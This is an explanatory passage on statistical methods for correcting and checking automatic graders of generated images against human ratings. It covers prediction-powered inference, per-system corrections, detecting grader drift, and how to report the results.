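A sample of human ratings can do more than confirm or discredit a grader, because it can also correct the score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many automatic scores with a few trusted measurements. The grader scores all the pictures, people rate a random sample, and the team subtracts the average difference between them:

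corrected rate = grader's rate on all pictures − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of 10,000 pictures. On a random sample of 400, the verdicts are as follows:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 67% | 12% | 79% |
| Grader fails | 4% | 17% | 21% |
| Total | 71% | 29% | 100% |

The grader is 79 − 71 = 8 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

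The margin of error has two parts, one from the sample and one from the full set. For each sampled picture, the difference between the grader's verdict and the people's is +1 in 12% of cases, −1 in 4% and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The grader's verdicts on the full set have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The 95% margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.1536/400 + 0.16/10,000) = 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.039

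or about 4 points. The human ratings alone would give 71%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/400), or 4.4 points. So the 10,000 automatic scores narrow the margin by only half a point, as much as 115 more human ratings would. Grading a million pictures would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400.

With a worse grader, the correction can even widen the margin. If the disagreements were 16% and 8%, the grader would still be 8 points too generous on average, but the margin would grow to 4.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that depends on how informative the grader is:

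corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all pictures − grader's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which gives 71.6% with a margin of 3.6 points. If a grader's verdicts are unrelated to people's, the best weight is 0, and the estimate uses only the human ratings.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Here the grader passes 67 of every 71 pictures that people accept (94%) and fails 17 of every 29 that they reject (59%). The formula is

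corrected rate = (grader's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and gives 72.9%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.53 here. It approaches 0 for a grader that hardly distinguishes good pictures from bad ones, and dividing by it then magnifies every error.

How much human work a grader saves depends on how well its scores correlate with human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied comparisons of two translation systems on the same inputs. With many automatic scores, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the ratings, 0.5 saves a quarter and 0.3 saves 9%. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in human ratings, so they could reduce the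 standard deviation of an estimate by no more than about 4%. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites another limit, which applies to strong models. When the judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels.

The correction is valid only if the sample is random and the team hasn't tuned the grader on it. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, people review the pictures whose grades the judge flags as uncertain. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the flagged pictures are not a random sample. The judge presumably errs more often on them, so using its average error on those pictures to correct the score for the rest would overcorrect it.

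*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human raters' errors also enter the corrected score. If raters overlook a malformed hand in 5% of pictures and accept them, the corrected rate is 5 points too high. Several raters should therefore judge at least part of the sample. In Bhatnagar's first human check, two researchers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures, while one of them and the first labeller agreed on 93 of another 100.

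### Why each system needs its own correction

Suppose the grader in the example passes 78% of a second generator's pictures, and that rate is only 2 points too high. The corrected rates are then 72% for the first generator and 76% for the second, although the first scored 2 points higher before correction. Applying the first generator's 8-point correction to both would give 72% and 70%. A shared correction leaves the comparison as biased as before, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the gap between them.

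With 400 ratings for each generator, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 5 points, so even the corrected lead of 4 points would be inconclusive. Using the same prompts for both generators usually helps, because differences in prompt difficulty then partly cancel out. Gao and colleagues found that this pairing was generally more efficient for translation, although theory doesn't guarantee it.

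Unequal errors do occur with pictures. In the comparison of RL with best-of-16, the detector gave one method the higher score and the vision-language judges gave it to the other. Applying the same correction to both systems can make such a bias worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of sensitivity and specificity widened Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

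The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model's score separately with *PPI++* recovered the right order but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points. Separate corrections are therefore necessary, but they can't fully make up for a judge this poor.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and sharing a correction only if the difference is close to zero. Passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction turned a true 0.3-point lead for Gemma 3 into an 8.9-point deficit.

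### Deciding when to check again

Scores can change because the generator has changed or because the grader has. This matters most for commercial vision-language models, which their owners can update without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated. The current judge rescores some of these items at regular intervals. Since the items and their human ratings don't change, any shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. Li tested this on text, using chatbot answers and summaries. After a silent switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120.

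Testing for a change at the 5% level every time a new result arrives is common, but in Li's experiments it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. *Who Drifted* instead keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each anchor item by a factor that averages 1 if the judge hasn't changed. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. A team that checks only a few times a year can use a simpler rule. With ten planned checks, testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

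For a frozen extractor, an anchor set tests the software. If the same files get different scores, someone has changed the resizing, the weights or the question. But an anchor set can't detect grader drift, because old pictures don't contain the styles and faults of new generators. Detecting drift requires new human ratings of new pictures. Kamath and colleagues used such ratings to show that the original GenEval had drifted, so they built GenEval 2.

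A team should decide before it sees the results what will lead to a new round of ratings. Reasonable triggers are:

- a new family of generators, or a major new version of the current one
- any change to the grader, its software, its questions or the mix of prompts
- a score better than that of real photographs
- a training score that improves while a held-out score gets worse
- a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed

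The team should also decide how large a change in the grader's error it will tolerate. In the example, the grader scored 8 points too high. If a second sample of 400 ratings has a similar spread of disagreements, the two estimates of this error must differ by about 5.4 points before the team can distinguish the change from chance. With 1,600 ratings in each round, a change of 2.7 points would be enough.

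Each important kind of prompt needs its own check. Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. Monitoring all topics together never detected the decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items, but monitoring each topic separately did. Similarly, if a grader became unreliable on images of hands, the problem could go unnoticed when those images are pooled with thousands of landscapes.

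### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to tell whether a score is corrected or uncorrected. A good report for the example would be: "People would accept an estimated 72% of the pictures (95% interval 68% to 76%), based on 10,000 automatic scores and 400 randomly chosen pictures rated by people. The uncorrected score was 80%."

Fiedler's checklist for language-model judges includes the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system, the size of the human sample, and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. For generated images, the report should also name the exact network file and state whether each extractor was used in training, selection or the final test, along with the usual details of seeds and error bars. If each published image is the best of several candidates, the report should also give the number of candidates. When the grader is poor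 for one of the systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Alternatives to a fixed grader

The table compares a fixed extractor with the main alternatives. The times are for a single graphics card, and the prices are rough calculations explained below.

| Grader | Cost | Comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed extractor (DINOv2) | about 25 minutes per generator | same files and software give the same score, but its meaning can drift |
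| Classifier trained afresh for each generator | about 35 minutes per generator | every score comes from a different network |
| Grader replaced at intervals | new human ratings and rescoring of old pictures, plus training if the grader is custom-made | breaks at each replacement unless the old pictures still exist |
| Open vision-language judge | 1.4 to 2.8 hours per 10,000 pictures | as good as a fixed extractor if the version and questions stay fixed |
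| Commercial vision-language judge | about $16 to $73 per 10,000 pictures, probably more | the owner can change or withdraw the model |
| Standing human comparisons | at least $8 per 400 votes | raters and competing generators change over time |

Ristori and colleagues developed the saliency-accuracy score (SAS), which uses no pretrained extractor. For each generator they train a small network from scratch on 45,000 real and 45,000 generated pictures to tell the two apart. If it often fails, the generated pictures are probably realistic. But such networks can detect differences that people don't notice, so their accuracy is often close to 100% even for good generators. The score therefore adds a second measurement:

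SAS = *a* + *a*¹⁰⁰ × (1 − *s*)

Here *a* is the network's accuracy and *s* is a rescaled measure, taken from saliency maps, of how strongly individual pixels influence its output. In many cases *s* was larger for generators whose pictures people found more realistic, so a lower SAS indicates more realistic pictures. Because *a* is raised to the 100th power, the second term matters only when the accuracy is nearly perfect. At an accuracy of 95%, *a*¹⁰⁰ is 0.006, and at 99% it is 0.37.

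The table shows its correlations with the human error rates from the 2023 study alongside those of the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. The ideal correlation is −1.

| Dataset | SAS | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN Bedroom | −0.96 | −0.93 |
| FFHQ | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.76 |

SAS was the only score in the comparison with a significant correlation on all four datasets. Its advantage is clearest on FFHQ portraits, though with nine generators the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.98 to −0.59. On ImageNet the interval runs from −0.91 to −0.15. These figures may also be slightly optimistic, because the group compared eight ways of summarising the saliency maps on the same ratings, and the one it uses did best overall. With a simple average instead of the median, the ImageNet correlation weakened to −0.58 and was no longer significant.

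Each network learns to detect the faults of one generator, not to judge realism in general. On portraits, the networks recognised 99.5% of fakes from the generator they had trained on but only 0.03% of fakes from the others. A developer therefore can't reuse a network for the next generator, and two generators' scores differ partly because different networks produced them. The published error bars cover different sets of pictures but not repeated training of the classifier, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary from one training run to the next.

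Ristori and colleagues consider their method too slow for choosing among many checkpoints, since evaluating 40 would take about 23 hours. It is probably best used as a second opinion on finished generators, especially for kinds of pictures that no pretrained extractor handles well. It measures only realism, so it can't replace checking whether an image matches its prompt.

Replacing a grader seems to change generators' scores more than their ranking. *KnowVis* (2026) tested ten text-to-image models on prompts that require knowledge of the world and repeated the grading with other vision-language judges. The new judges agreed with people on 91% to 92% of the individual questions, slightly less often than the original judge, and the top two models stayed the same under all of them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, found the same for text. Stricter judges lowered the pass rates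 but kept the ranking, and correcting for each judge's average difference from human grades largely restored the rates. This correction works only if the new judge's error is the same for every system, so a team should run the old and new graders together for a while and compare them on each generator.

Training a new judge can take a lot of human work. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) trained its judge on more than 130,000 pictures with prompts, rated by 80 annotators from art academies, with at least three people reviewing each picture. On a separate set of pictures, the judge ranked 18 generators in an order that correlated strongly with the experts' own. The training set's 390,000 or more reviews would cost at least $7,800 even at the two cents per judgement that Zhou and colleagues paid crowd workers in 2019 for a simple real-or-fake question, and expert reviews cost far more. Marjit and colleagues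 avoided human ratings by training on 250,000 responses from a larger model, but a judge trained this way may also learn that model's mistakes.

For most teams, an existing vision-language judge is cheaper. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.49 seconds per picture and used 16.8 GiB of graphics memory. The 32B version took 0.99 seconds and used 62.8 GiB, while the detector-based checker took 0.78 seconds and used 6.3 GiB. The table's prices for commercial judges are based on the $0.00156 per call that Li reports for a strong text judge. The lower price covers one call per picture, and the higher one covers an average of 4.66 separate questions. Pictures usually need more input than Li's short texts, so the real price is probably higher.

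Human judgment remains the standard for all of these methods, and simple votes are cheap compared with training a generator. At two cents each, the 400 votes needed to measure a preference between two generators to within 5 percentage points would cost $8. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten generators would cost $360. Careful answers about each part of a prompt take longer and cost more.

Standing comparisons, in which visitors to a website keep voting between pairs of results, provide fresh ratings of current systems. But the ratings depend on who votes and which systems take part, so they are hard to compare from one year to the next. They can also be manipulated. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* cites evidence that companies with access to private testing can game Chatbot Arena, a website that runs such comparisons for language models. A company that tests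 many versions privately and publishes only the best is applying best-of-N selection to human votes, so part of the winner's lead may be luck.

### Matching the checks to the use

How much checking a score needs depends on how different the compared images are, how hard anyone has optimised for the score, and how serious a mistake would be.

| Use | What the score can do | Checks it needs |
|---|---|---|
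| Watching a training run | show whether one generator is still improving | the same settings and number of pictures each time; an extractor left out of training; a regular look at random samples |
| Comparing similar models | detect gaps larger than chance | several training runs per model; two different held-out extractors; human votes on paired pictures if the gap is small or the extractors disagree |
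| Ranking different families | suggest a provisional order | human ratings and a separate correction for every family; extractors from which none of the generators learned |
| Deciding a release | estimate how often known faults occur | new human ratings of a random sample, with pictures as users would get them; separate results for important faults and prompt types; a final grader that played no part in selection |
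| Serving as a reward | steer the training | a test for faults it misses before training starts; a held-out grader of a different kind; human ratings during training, with a rule for stopping; a final comparison by people |
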